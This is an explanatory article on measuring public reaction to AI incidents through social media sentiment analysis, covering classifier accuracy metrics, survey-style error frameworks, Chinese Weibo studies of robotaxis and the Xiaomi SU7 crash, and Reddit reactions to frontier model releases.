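# Tracking public reaction to AI incidents through social media sentiment

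## What does a sentiment tracker measure?

A social media sentiment tracker collects public posts about a subject, uses software to label their tone, and reports the totals. Companies use trackers to monitor their brands, governments to spot discontent early, and researchers to study how people respond to events. The result is usually a line on a chart or a pair of bars, which readers tend to take for public opinion.

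Posts about artificial intelligence often follow an AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or in which many people believe it did. Examples include a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian and a chatbot giving a suicidal teenager dangerous advice. Other waves of posts follow the release of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the products built on them, such as the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

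### From one post to a total

Suppose a robotaxi hits a parked van and a passer-by writes, "Robotaxi just hit a van outside my office. Great work, geniuses. Still trust it more than my brother's driving." Getting from this post to a published figure takes five steps.

The analyst first retrieves posts that contain certain keywords or hashtags, called retrieval terms. Here the terms are "robotaxi" and the operator's name, so the search finds the passer-by's post, which contains "robotaxi", but misses a neighbour's post about "one of those driverless things". The analyst then filters out advertisements, posts from automated accounts, copies, and posts about a video game featuring robotaxis.

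In the third step, software called a classifier assigns each post a label. The right label depends on what the analyst wants to know. Sentiment is the tone of the text, which can be positive, neutral or negative. Stance is the writer's position for or against a specified thing, called the target. Our passer-by is scornful about the people who built this car but mildly in favour of the claim that robotaxis drive better than humans, and a single tone label cannot record both attitudes.

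Fourth, the analyst combines the labels into a single figure. Suppose 1,000 posts remain from the day of the crash, and the classifier labels 200 positive, 250 neutral and 550 negative. Subtracting the negative share from the positive share gives a net sentiment of −35 points. The analyst must also choose whether to count every post or count each account once. If 40 of the negative posts came from one account and every other post came from a different account, counting each account once leaves 511 negative posts out of 961, and the net figure becomes −32.

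The last step is to compare net sentiment over time or between groups. If it was −10 the week before, it has fallen by 25 points. People may have turned against robotaxis, or the crash may have drawn in people who already disliked them but had never posted about them. The second case would be a composition effect, where the total moves because different people are posting, while nobody's opinion changes.

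### Three kinds of classifier

The oldest kind is a word list. People rate words in advance as positive or negative, and the software adds up the ratings of the words it finds. VADER, a popular list with extra rules for negation, capitals and exclamation marks, gives each text a score from −1 to +1; analysts usually call a text positive at 0.05 or above and negative at −0.05 or below. Word lists need little computing power, and anyone can see why a text got its score. But they count "great" and "trust" as positive whatever the context, so they would probably score the robotaxi post as praise.

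Developers make a fine-tuned model by taking a language model already trained on a large body of general text and training it further on thousands of posts that people have labelled. The model can learn that "great work, geniuses" is rarely a compliment if those posts include enough similar sarcasm. It may do badly on text that differs from its training examples, such as posts about car crashes if it was trained on film reviews, or posts with 2026 slang if it was trained on posts from 2022.

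An analyst can prompt a general-purpose language model in ordinary words, for instance by asking whether the author supports or opposes the robotaxi operator, and the model returns a label. This needs no training examples and makes it easy to ask about stance toward a specific target. But rewording the instruction or changing the model version can shift the labels, and even a fluent model makes mistakes. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that used language models to match 1,901 AI incidents with company filings, lists among its limitations the risk that the models misread an incident or a passage.

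### How often is the classifier right?

Analysts check the software against a validation sample, which is a set of posts that people have labeled by hand. Suppose the sample has 200 posts and the human coders label 80 of them negative. The classifier labels 100 posts negative, including 60 of the coders' 80.

Precision is the share of posts given a label that deserve it, here 60 out of 100, or 0.60. Recall is the share of posts deserving the label that get it: 60 out of 80, or 0.75. A classifier can buy one at the expense of the other. Calling every post negative would bring recall to 1 and drag precision down to 0.40. Researchers therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low:

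F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35 = 0.67.

All of this treats the human labels as correct, but people disagree too. Suppose two coders label the same 100 posts as negative or not negative. They agree that 40 are negative and 40 are not, and they disagree on the other 20. They agree 80% of the time, but because each labeled half the posts negative, they would be expected to agree on 50% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved, which here is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

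The correction matters most when most posts get the same label. If each coder calls 90 of the 100 posts negative, they would agree on 82% by chance. Coders who agree on 84% then have a kappa of only 0.11, though their raw agreement is higher than the first pair's. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but is calculated as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For the first pair of coders, it also comes to 0.60 (1 − 0.200 ÷ 0.503). Alpha can be used with more than two coders and with missing labels, and it can give more weight to a disagreement between positive and negative than to one between positive and neutral.

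### The chain from posts to the public

A good F1 score shows that the software labels posts as people would. Concluding from those labels that "the public has turned against robotaxis" requires several more inferences. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapts survey researchers' error framework to identify what can go wrong in those inferences. It separates measurement errors, which distort what a study takes people to think, from representation errors, which distort whose views the study counts.

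Measurement can fail before any software runs if the label does not match the opinion being studied. Pollsters ask Americans whether they approve of how the president is handling the job, but a count of positive tweets about the president will also include compliments on the president's family. Similarly, a sad post about a crash victim is negative in tone but may contain no judgement of self-driving cars.

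The next link is the inference from the labelled posts to all relevant posts. Precision and recall apply to retrieval terms as well as to classifiers. If 900 of the 1,000 retrieved posts concern the crash, and people wrote 1,500 posts about it in total, the terms have a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.60. Sen and colleagues point out that later filtering can usually fix low precision, but only a new collection can recover the posts that the search missed. The missed posts may also differ from the rest, because people who use a nickname for a company, or don't name it, may be younger or angrier than average. The framework's term for this is trace selection error, where a "trace" is anything a user leaves behind on a platform.

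The next step is to generalize from posts to the platform's users. Most users write nothing about a given crash, and those who write more count for more, which is an instance of user selection error. Platforms also influence what people post. Trending lists direct attention to some topics, and users who expect hostility or a ban may keep quiet. Sen and colleagues call these distortions platform affordances error.

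The last link, from users to the public, is subject to platform coverage error because the people on a platform differ from the people off it. Researchers can try to correct for this by poststratification, which means dividing users into groups (by age and sex, say) and weighting each group's estimate by its known share of the population. The correction introduces adjustment error if researchers don't know which group each user belongs to, or if the users in a group don't resemble the non-users in it.

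Each link introduces its own errors, so accuracy at one doesn't correct errors at another. A classifier with an F1 of 1 would label every retrieved post correctly, but the tracker would still miss the neighbour who mentioned the "driverless thing".

### Where the practice came from

Some sentiment trackers descend from an attempt to replace telephone polls. In *From Tweets to Polls* (2010), O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues took a billion Twitter messages from 2008 and 2009, kept those containing a chosen keyword, and for each day divided the number with a positive word by the number with a negative one. For "jobs", the ratio averaged over 15 days had a correlation of 0.73 with Gallup's daily poll of economic confidence, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one. For "obama", the correlation with the president's 2009 job approval was about as high.

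The same paper contains most of the warnings that critics later raised. "Job", in the singular, correlated with the Gallup poll at 0.10 and "economy" at 0.07. The "obama" ratio had no real relation to the 2008 election polls. The word list made many mistakes on individual messages, such as counting the verb "will" as the noun, which the list marks as positive. O'Connor and colleagues argued that such errors would cancel out over many messages, but conceded in a footnote that they might not if, for example, certain groups write in dialects that are harder to analyse.

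Gayo-Avello (2012), in *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data*, reviewed later election forecasts and judged Twitter's predictive power to have been "rather exaggerated". For consumer confidence, the early success, Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues report in *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy* that the link with "jobs" tweets held through 2011 and then disappeared. Yet Cody, Reagan and colleagues (2016), in *Public Opinion Polling with Twitter*, scored tweets with a different word list and found that those containing "job", a keyword that had failed earlier, matched a consumer survey much better from 2011 on. With enough keywords, smoothing windows and time lags to choose from, some match with a poll is likely to turn up by luck, so a match deserves trust only once it has held up in new data.

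The practice developed differently in China. The Chinese term *yuqing* is translated as "public opinion", though it carries the sense of what the ruled say about matters that concern their rulers. Hu and Chen (2017), in *Yuqing*, trace how the Communist Party's tightening control of online speech gave rise to an industry for monitoring it. ChinaFile's *Message Control* reviewed some 3,100 government procurement notices from 2007 to 2020 and found buyers well beyond the propaganda departments, including courts, hospitals, tax offices and the traffic police of Lanzhou. In 2013, a Beijing newspaper put the number of people monitoring opinion online at two million. The South China Morning Post reported that the labour ministry recognised "online public opinion analyst" as an official profession that same year.

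When the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang died in February 2020, a monitoring company began a report on the public's grief and anger within hours, with advice on how officials should respond and which rumours to shut down. Unlike pollsters, officials wanted early warning and a chance to steer the public's reaction. The state can also remove the posts it counts, so researchers who study Weibo, China's main microblogging platform, have to account for the authorities' edits to the record.

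### How an event gets onto the list

Many studies of AI incidents start from a public database, and two of these databases are prominent. Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide what counts as an incident, including alleged harms and near misses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that uses language models to sort articles from a news service. It separates incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where harm was plausible. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

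A gap that size suggests that neither number is a count of actual AI failures. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel in which someone has to notice the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. A shocking chatbot reply in English that goes viral easily passes these stages, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably never will. Even at the last stage, reports often leave editors unsure of the cause and extent of the harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) treats that uncertainty as unavoidable.

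The AI Incident Database also reflects the habits of a few people, since 123 named contributors supplied 84% of its 5,866 submissions. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that a single prolific submitter often supplies many of the articles filed under an incident, and that one such person described stopping when the articles grew repetitive or time ran out. The number of articles therefore doesn't measure how much attention an incident got. In the batch of 148 entries added between May and July 2026, twelve consecutive ones concern Kosovo. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) explains that the editor had seen reports of faked election videos there and went looking for earlier cases. The same batch includes a robotaxi that struck two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, China, in December 2025. The entry appeared about five months or more later, so anyone who began collecting posts that day would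 have missed the reaction.

Growth in the counts is therefore hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A rise like that combines more harm per use, more use and more reporting. But the OECD (2025) notes on its monitor's website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

*Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026), a text analysis of 3,494 records from the OECD monitor, reports a much larger growth figure, but its numbers are inconsistent. It states that monthly incidents rose 4.6-fold after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, from 12.0 to 95.9, which is an eightfold rise. The two monthly rates do match the paper's totals (1,288 incidents in 107 months, then 2,206 in 23). The yearly counts don't, because 892 incidents for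 2023 and 198 for 2024 up to October would leave more than 1,100 for December 2022 alone. Until someone reconciles these numbers, the safe reading is that recorded incidents rose steeply, by an unknown factor.

Its figure for the United States is arithmetically correct, since 1,678 of 3,494 incidents is 48.0%. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) finds a similar share, 46.9%, in a third database, AIAAIC. The agreement is weak evidence of where AI does harm, because these collections rely on much the same English-language press.

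The text analysis also ran VADER over the records, and 61.2% came out positive, even though the records describe wrongful arrests, fatal crashes and sexual deepfakes. Texts about ChatGPT and generative AI averaged +0.59 on VADER's scale, while those about self-driving cars averaged −0.08. VADER scored titles, topic terms and summaries of about 150 words, drawn mainly from news reports and official documents, and the paper attributes the positive tone to journalistic convention. No member of the public wrote any of this text in reaction to an incident. To learn how people responded to a crash, a researcher has to look at what they posted on social media.

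## How is a crisis tracked on Weibo?

Researchers who want to know how people in China reacted to an event usually use Weibo. Its users write short public posts, repost other people's with comments, and mark a topic by putting it between two hash signs. The posts are dated and searchable, and a web crawler can copy them.

### From a video to the trending list

On 22 May 2021, a driver in Dalian, China, ran a red light and hit a group of pedestrians, killing five. According to *A Public Opinion Propagation Model for Human-Made Disasters*, influential accounts rapidly reposted videos of the scene, and two plain descriptions of the crash became trending topics. Investigators then confirmed that the driver had acted on purpose, and the next day a new hashtag about the motive, revenge, went viral. An analyst who searched only for the first day's hashtags would have missed much of the second day's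 anger.

Much of the spread of a crisis on Weibo happens through its trending list. *Attention dynamics on the Chinese social media Sina Weibo* (Cui and Kertész, 2020) describes this Hot Search List, which shows the 50 most popular hashtags, is refreshed every minute, and sometimes carries advertisements in third and sixth place. According to *Competition for popularity and interventions on a Chinese microblogging site* (2022), the ranking combines searches for the hashtag, posts and reposts about it, the number of times people read them, and the rate at which people interact with its results page. Clicking through to a hashtag counts as searching for it, so a topic on the list gains searches partly by being there, and a count of later posts partly measures the list's effect. Deleted posts and paid posters distort the count further, as a later section explains.

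Search terms have to keep up with the story as it changes, including its false claims. When a bus fell from a bridge in Chongqing in October 2018, many early posts blamed a woman, accusing her of driving on the wrong side of the road in high heels. *How Does Public Opinion Evolve in the Post-Truth Era?* collected 66,201 texts about the case using search phrases that included "Chongqing female driver wearing high heels". Omitting such phrases would lose many posts by people who believed the rumour, but including them raises the share of posts that repeat or rebut it, so the choice affects how angry the public appears.

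### Keywords, labels and a daily index

*Tracking Public Opinion in China through Various Stages of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Gao, Hua and Luo, 2020) used a procedure that many later Weibo studies share. Its posts up to 18 February 2020 came from a data competition, and the researchers collected posts from then until 15 April by crawling Weibo with keywords related to the virus. People had labelled 99,913 of the posts positive, neutral or negative. The researchers trained a classifier on 70% of these with fastText, a simple and very fast program that averages numerical representations of a post's words and picks a label from the average. The classifier's precision on the other 30% was 68%. The paper gives no recall and no separate figures for the three labels, so it is unclear whether the classifier missed more negative posts than positive ones.

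The classifier then labelled the remaining posts, about 900,000 of them, and the researchers computed a daily score:

Sentiment index = (positive − negative) ÷ (positive + negative).

The index runs from −1 to +1 and leaves out neutral posts, which were the majority, so it varies more than the net sentiment described earlier. In the first period, 16.5% of men's posts were positive and 9.9% were negative. In the second, 16.6% were positive and 4.5% were negative. The index for men rises from 0.25 to 0.57, although the positive share barely moved. Net sentiment, which keeps neutral posts in the denominator, rises from +6.6 to +12.1 points. The data for the two periods also come from different sources, which may explain some of the change.

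Gao and colleagues tried to explain the dips in the curve by comparing them with timelines of the pandemic. The index fell sharply around 20 January, when the authorities announced that the virus could pass between people, and the lockdown of Wuhan followed within days. This match is convincing because the fall was large and appeared in most regions at once. They suggest two possible causes for a smaller dip around 7 March, the collapse of a quarantine hotel in Quanzhou and the infection of an Italian party leader. During a pandemic there is bad news on almost any date, so an analyst who looks for an explanation after seeing a dip will usually find one.

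A sentiment curve can mislead about what people thought even when the comments are labelled correctly. During the floods in Zhengzhou in July 2021, comments were most positive when disaster struck the city's metro, probably because users were encouraging the victims. *Investigating the Influencing Factors and Correlation Between Popularity and Emotion* reports that the negative share reached 60% only on 29 July, after the casualty figures came out and attention turned to the government's preparations. A tracker that treated positive comments as approval of the authorities would have shown approval peaking during the metro disaster.

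Some researchers replace the three tones with named emotions. *Awakening, condensation, and sedimentation* did this for a 2023 scandal in which a student found what looked like a rat's head in a canteen meal and officials insisted it was duck neck. Disgust accounted for 38.5% of posts, anger for 28.1% and satire for 17.5%. A three-way classifier would at best have labelled all of these posts "negative", and it might have mistaken some of the satire for praise.

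### Rating a crisis

Officials and companies often want a warning level more than a curve, and some Weibo users know this. In February 2022, after a video showed a woman chained up in a village in Xuzhou, one user asked others to repost a message until it reached 200,000 reposts and became "a Level 1 public opinion event", hoping the central government would then send its own investigators. *The Art of Storytelling in Authoritarian Regimes* (2025) reproduces the post. Reposts like these work as signatures on a petition, so an analyst who counts them as spontaneous reactions misreads them.

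Meng, Xiao and Wang (2022), in *Rating the Crisis of Online Public Opinion Using a Multi-Level Index System*, rate a crisis using 18 indicators, which they chose by removing those that largely duplicated others from a longer list. Some measure volume, such as the number of posts, comments, likes and reads. Others measure how fast those counts are growing, or how many followers the people posting have. Three count positive, negative and neutral posts and comments, which are labelled by a neural network that scored an F1 of 0.87 on a ready-made Chinese dataset.

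The event then receives one of four levels, from 4 (light) to 1 (the most serious). Each level has a benchmark value for each indicator, and the method asks which level's benchmarks the event most resembles. For negative posts and comments the benchmarks are 1,800 for Level 1, then 1,200, 600 and 200. Suppose an event has 1,300. Its distances from the four benchmarks are 500, 100, 700 and 1,100. The method turns each distance into a closeness score:

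closeness = (smallest distance + ρ × largest distance) ÷ (this distance + ρ × largest distance),

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst chooses. With ρ at 0.5, the scores are 0.62 for Level 1, 1.00 for Level 2, 0.52 for Level 3 and 0.39 for Level 4. After repeating this for every indicator, the analyst averages the scores for each level, and the level with the highest average wins.

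Meng and colleagues set the indicators' benchmarks and weights with the Delphi method, which collects judgements from a panel of experts over several rounds, and discarded the highest and lowest scores. The procedure did not include checking the experts' numbers against crises that got out of control. The Level 1 benchmark for reposts is 3,800, less than a fiftieth of the number the Weibo user in 2022 thought necessary. In the printed formula, an indicator's weight multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator, so it cancels out and has no effect on the rating. The software may have used a different formula.

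The researchers tested the index on one event, a customer's dispute with a Mercedes-Benz dealer in Xi'an in April 2019, and recalculated the level every two hours. With all 18 indicators, the warning came about eight hours earlier than with smaller sets. The test included no dispute that faded before becoming a crisis, so it doesn't show how often the index would raise a false alarm. Most of the indicators also count activity regardless of opinion, so a dispute can climb towards Level 1 because many people joined in, whichever side they took.

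### Baidu's robotaxis go viral

The best documented Weibo reaction to an AI product on the roads was to Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. In July 2024 the service became a national talking point, largely because of its possible effect on taxi drivers' jobs. Caixin Global's *Robotaxi crash in Hunan stokes fears of regulatory backlash* (2025) dates a "policy cooling-off period" for the industry to mid-2024.

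Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Surge in Public Interest in Transportation*, collected 36,096 posts and comments from January to July 2024 that were tagged with the service's name. They removed posts by official media, using a list of account names and a keyword search. Nine people then labelled a sample by hand. Once overlong and meaningless texts were removed, the sample contained 2,697 posts: 1,089 positive, 659 neutral, 629 negative and 320 marked "drop", meaning irrelevant. The researchers used four fifths of the sample to fine-tune a Chinese version of BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, and kept one fifth for testing. They then used the model to label the rest of the collection.

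The paper's monthly table accounts for 21,368 posts. The other 14,700 or so were presumably removed in cleaning or labelled "drop". From January to June, the model labelled 392 of 1,771 posts negative, or 22%. In July, it labelled 6,552 of 19,597 negative, or 33%. The neutral share stayed at 24%, so the positive share fell by as much as the negative share rose, and net sentiment dropped from +32 to +9 points. The negative share rose from 19% on July 8 to 37% on July 12, the busiest day.

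| Period in 2024 | Posts | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April | 344 | 18% | 46% |
| May | 742 | 16% | 58% |
| June | 685 | 31% | 54% |
| 1 to 14 July | 19,597 | 33% | 43% |
| 8 July | 970 | 19% | 72% |
| 9 July | 404 | 34% | 45% |
| 12 July | 6,226 | 37% | 39% |
| 14 July | 1,405 | 30% | 34% |

The negative share almost doubled between May and June, when only a few hundred people a month were posting, so these figures don't fit well with the usual summary that sentiment soured when the topic went viral. The climb from 19% to 37% also starts from an unusual day, 8 July, when the model labelled 702 of 970 posts positive. The negative share was 34% by the 9th and stayed between 30% and 38% for the rest of the period.

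According to the abstract, negative comments rose after Apollo Go became a hot topic "on July 21", but the data end on 14 July. Posting peaked on the 12th, so "21" is probably a slip for "12".

The calm months may not be a good baseline either. Baidu held a large promotional event in Wuhan on 15 May, which probably explains much of that month's enthusiasm. One of the paper's sample posts, from January, offers a ride straight to Wuhan's airport for the Spring Festival and reads like an advertisement. If many of the early posts were company publicity, sentiment fell partly because ordinary users' posts came to outnumber them.

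The classifier chose the same label as the human coders for 59% of the test posts. Answering "positive" every time would have matched about 40% of the labelled set, so the model had learned something. With only about 540 test posts, the accuracy figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Wang and colleagues don't report which labels the model confuses. The true negative share in July was higher than 33% if the model often mistakes sarcasm for praise, and lower if it treats any mention of unemployment as negative. A later section covers how far such errors can distort a total.

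The labels mix tone with stance. The coding rules treat dissatisfied or abusive language as a sign that the writer wants development of the service paused. But some users complained about the safety operators in some of the cars because they wanted the cars to be fully driverless. Others praised robotaxis by insulting human drivers for smoking and chatting. A coder who followed the rules literally would have counted both groups as opponents.

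Counting posts is enough to show the surge in attention, without a classifier. There were 685 posts in all of June and 6,226 on a single day in July. The researchers' reading of the posts also supports the account of what people argued about, with jobs and safety on one side and technology and pleasant rides on the other. The mood probably worsened between May and July, but the size of the change is unknown.

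### Nine years of posts about self-driving cars

A longer series might show whether July 2024 was part of a trend. For *Attention and attitudes of Chinese social media users towards autonomous vehicles*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) collected 616,355 Weibo posts from 2015 to 2023 with the keywords "autonomous vehicle" and "unmanned vehicle". They removed duplicates, irrelevant posts and posts from outside China, which left 320,469. They labelled 5,000 of these by hand, 3,026 as positive and 1,974 as negative, and used them to fine-tune another Chinese BERT model. The model's labels matched the human ones on 91.88% of the test posts.

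That looks far better than 0.59, but the task was easier. There was no neutral or "drop" label, and always answering "positive" would have scored about 0.61. In the Apollo Go sample, more than a third of the posts were neutral or irrelevant, and those are often the hard cases. A two-way classifier also has to label every plain news item positive or negative. For example, an announcement that Beijing has opened another road for testing expresses no opinion, but the classifier is more likely to label it positive than negative.

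From 2015 to 2019, about 90% of posts each year were classified as positive. After 2020, the number of positive posts levelled off at around 40,000 a year while the number of negative ones kept growing, and the negative share peaked in 2023. This shift could have happened without anyone who had praised the cars changing their mind. Traffic accidents were the largest negative topic, and posts calling the cars unreliable jumped in 2023. Two fatal crashes abroad, one involving a Tesla and the other an Uber test car that hit a pedestrian, also produced spikes.

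Li and colleagues also identified 86,759 individual users, 63% of them men. Of the 45,832 whose profiles gave an age between 18 and 75, half were 31 to 45, although the share aged 18 to 30 grew over the years. Users identified as men or women wrote 184,701 posts. The other 135,768, or 42% of the total, seem to have come mostly from organisations such as media outlets, companies, universities and government agencies. The chart of positive and negative posts includes them. Because some of these organisations, such as carmakers, have good reasons to be positive about self-driving cars, the chart is a poor guide to the level of public enthusiasm. It may still be a fair guide to the direction of change if the organisations' share of posts stayed roughly constant, but the paper gives no yearly figures for that share.

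Xie and Hou (2026), in *Mining public perceptions of shared autonomous vehicles in China*, follow public opinion into 2025 using more than 56,000 posts from Weibo, Xiaohongshu (also called RedNote) and Douyin. They found a sustained decline in sentiment in Wuhan, the centre of the 2024 argument, but not in Beijing or Shenzhen. The main themes were unemployment, cost, safety and convenience. The results suggest that the worries of July 2024 lasted in Wuhan, and they count against a single national trend.

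### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

Late on 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car was travelling along an expressway in Anhui province with its driver-assistance system on. Earlier in the trip, the car had warned the driver for apparently not holding the wheel. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead. The system warned of an obstacle, the driver took over, and seconds later the car hit a concrete barrier at 97 km/h and caught fire. All three people inside died. This account comes largely from Xiaomi's own data, as relayed in *Xiaomi shares fall after reports of deadly SU7 car crash* (Lew, 2025) and later reports.

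Xiaomi responded on Weibo on 1 April, after what Yang (2025) calls a 64-hour information vacuum in *The Impact of Media Public Opinion Pressure on a Company's Stock Price*. It confirmed that the assistance system had been on and published its preliminary timeline. In a second statement that evening, it said the police were investigating. Its founder, Lei Jun, offered condolences to the families and promised to cooperate with the police, according to Zhao (2025) in *Fatal car crash in Anhui raises public concern*. Xiaomi's shares fell by as much as 6.1% that day.

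According to Global Times' *Fatal highway accident sparks smart driving safety debate on social media* (2025), users disputed what "smart driving" means, discussed automatic emergency braking and battery safety, and called for carmakers to describe such features more clearly in their marketing. An analyst quoted in the article said that cars on sale in China generally offered only driver assistance, but that some manufacturers' advertising could lead buyers to expect full automation.

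Nobody yet knew the cause of the crash. Global Times still called it undetermined on 2 April, but the OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 AI-Driven Crash in China* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-written summary, attributed the deaths to a malfunction. The trade site Gasgoo later reported, in *Can Xiaomi EV Pass the 'Great Trust Test'?*, that investigations had found failures in recognising road signs, out-of-date map data and faulty emergency-braking logic. The people who wrote the early posts could have known little about the cause, which matters when judging whether they were right about the car.

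The crash received enormous attention, but very little of it was measured. Yang's paper states that "negative comments accounted for 34%", but the number is unusable because the paper doesn't say which comments were counted, who or what labelled them, or on which dates. If the number is roughly right, the other two thirds may include condolences, news reports and defences of Xiaomi by its many fans, none of which would count as negative.

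Yang compared Xiaomi's daily share returns in April 2025 with the number of negative news reports, the number of posts on Weibo and RedNote, and the volume of Baidu searches, each lagged by two days. More negative reports and posts were associated with lower returns, but more searches were associated with higher ones, which fits poorly with the paper's account of panic. The paper also concludes that discussion made the share price more volatile, although its model explains returns and doesn't include a measure of volatility. The data cover only about 20 trading days, in a month when new American tariffs were disrupting markets everywhere. The post counts also don't show whether the writers blamed Xiaomi, the driver or the roadworks.

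Evidence from outside the platform is a little firmer. Fortune's *Xiaomi EV sales fall after deadly crash, false advertising claims* (2025) reports that an analyst at the China Automobile Dealers Association posted figures showing that Xiaomi's car sales had been falling since mid-April, and that the authorities tightened the rules on promoting driver assistance. The crash was not the company's only problem that spring, as it also faced claims of false advertising.

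A better study of the reaction would have labelled stance toward each target separately, for instance with a prompted language model. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026), which examines the corrective notes that Weibo attaches to doubtful posts, prints the prompt it used to label comments as supporting, questioning or opposing a note, or as none of these. The model must first identify what the note claims and what the comment is about. If the two don't match, the comment counts as neutral. The model must not infer a stance from emotion, insults or punctuation, and must treat a rhetorical question that implies rejection as opposition. With similar rules, an analyst could have labelled each post about the SU7 separately for its stance toward Xiaomi, the driver and the phrase "smart driving". Each target would need its own validation sample, because a model that is good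 at spotting blame for a company may be bad at spotting blame for a dead driver.

### Incidents of 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan, some in the middle lanes of ring roads. Trapped passengers called the police, and videos of the stranded cars circulated on Weibo, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported that the police blamed a "system failure". Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that China had suspended new robotaxi licences by the end of April.

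No published study seems to have measured the Weibo reaction to the outage. The outage would be an unusually good test because it involves the same company, city and platform as the 2024 wave, but has a known starting hour and an obvious fault. Wang and colleagues put their model online, so a researcher could run it on the new posts. The researcher would first need to label a fresh sample by hand, given the model's limited accuracy and two more years of slang.

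Larger Weibo collections on AI exist. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) analysed 595,403 posts from 2023 and 2024 in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, but they tracked the general discussion of generative AI rather than a particular incident.

The closest 2026 study of a sudden loss, *When AI Companions Disappear* by Yuan, Wang and colleagues, uses posts from RedNote. In April 2026 five Chinese agencies issued rules for AI services that imitate human personality and offer emotional companionship. Before the rules took effect on 15 July, several large providers restricted or shut down user-created companions. The researchers used a language model to find relevant posts, checked its choices against human ones, and then read 89 posts, 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies themselves. They did not try to estimate how common each view was.

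Close reading let the researchers see whom people held responsible. Users compared the text of the rules with the companies' explanations, and some pointed to services still running as proof that the shutdowns had been avoidable. Others replied that the comparison was unfair because those services had different safeguards or functions. A tone classifier might well have labelled both sides of that argument negative.

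## How have users of X and Reddit reacted to frontier AI?

Outside China, the best evidence comes from Reddit, a site made up of topic forums called subreddits, and from X, formerly Twitter. Most of it consists of customers complaining about or celebrating product changes, such as a new model, the withdrawal of an old one or a tighter usage limit. Researchers have paid much less attention to how people react when AI harms someone.

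### Thirty-five releases on Reddit

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) is the broadest study of releases. It covers 668,063 posts, excluding comments, from 20 subreddits about AI companies and products between October 2022 and December 2025. About two thirds of the posts come from r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI.

To identify which model a post was about, the researchers gave a language model the post and a list of 189 models, arranged by company, product line, generation and version. The language model could record only what the poster had named, and 41.5% of mentions identified only a company. On 397 posts that one researcher had labelled by hand, it identified 83% of the mentions exactly.

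The same language model then labelled posts as positive, neutral or negative. The study calls this sentiment, but the model was prompted to label the author's view of the AI system, so the labels measure stance. For example, an upbeat product announcement counts as neutral unless its author endorses the product. To check the labels, three people labelled 150 posts. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.71. The classifier's F1 score against their majority label was 0.82, averaged over the three labels in proportion to their frequency. The classifier labelled 51 posts negative and 34 positive, compared with 42 and 26 for the people, so it tended to label neutral posts as positive or negative.

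Overall, 38% of posts were negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral. For OpenAI, the negative share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, with most of the increase matched by a drop in the neutral share. But for Anthropic's models, the positive share rose from about 20% to 35% between late 2023 and late 2025, and the negative share fell from 49% to 27%. A fitted trend line, which is less affected by unusual weeks at either end, shows a 12-point rise in the positive share and a 14-point fall in the negative share. The starting shares are also uncertain, since only 88 usable posts about Anthropic's models appeared in the eight weeks before it released Claude 3.

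Claude's own subreddits were harsher on it than other subreddits were, with 37% of posts negative compared with 29%. This makes it less likely that fans inflated Anthropic's figures, even though 86% of the posts about its models are from r/ClaudeAI.

For each of 35 releases, Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared posts about the company's models before and after the release, using two windows of equal length. The windows' length depended on how often the company released models. The GPT-5 figure is therefore the change in posts about OpenAI's models generally. The researchers used only posts that named a single model, so the figure leaves out posts that compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o by name, which was surely a common way to complain.

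| Release | Days each side | Posts before | Posts after | Change in positive share (points) | Change in negative share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46 | 2,264 | 3,879 | −1.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 7,588 | 9,106 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46 | 5,149 | 4,909 | +3.1 | −4.3 |
| Claude 4 | 55 | 1,058 | 3,128 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Claude 4.1 | 55 | 3,371 | 2,695 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| Claude 4.5 | 55 | 2,695 | 2,206 | +4.0 | −7.7 |
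| Gemini 2.5 | 104 | 1,805 | 4,130 | +3.7 | +0.1 |
| Grok 3 | 131 | 331 | 1,839 | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| Grok 4 | 131 | 1,676 | 3,745 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
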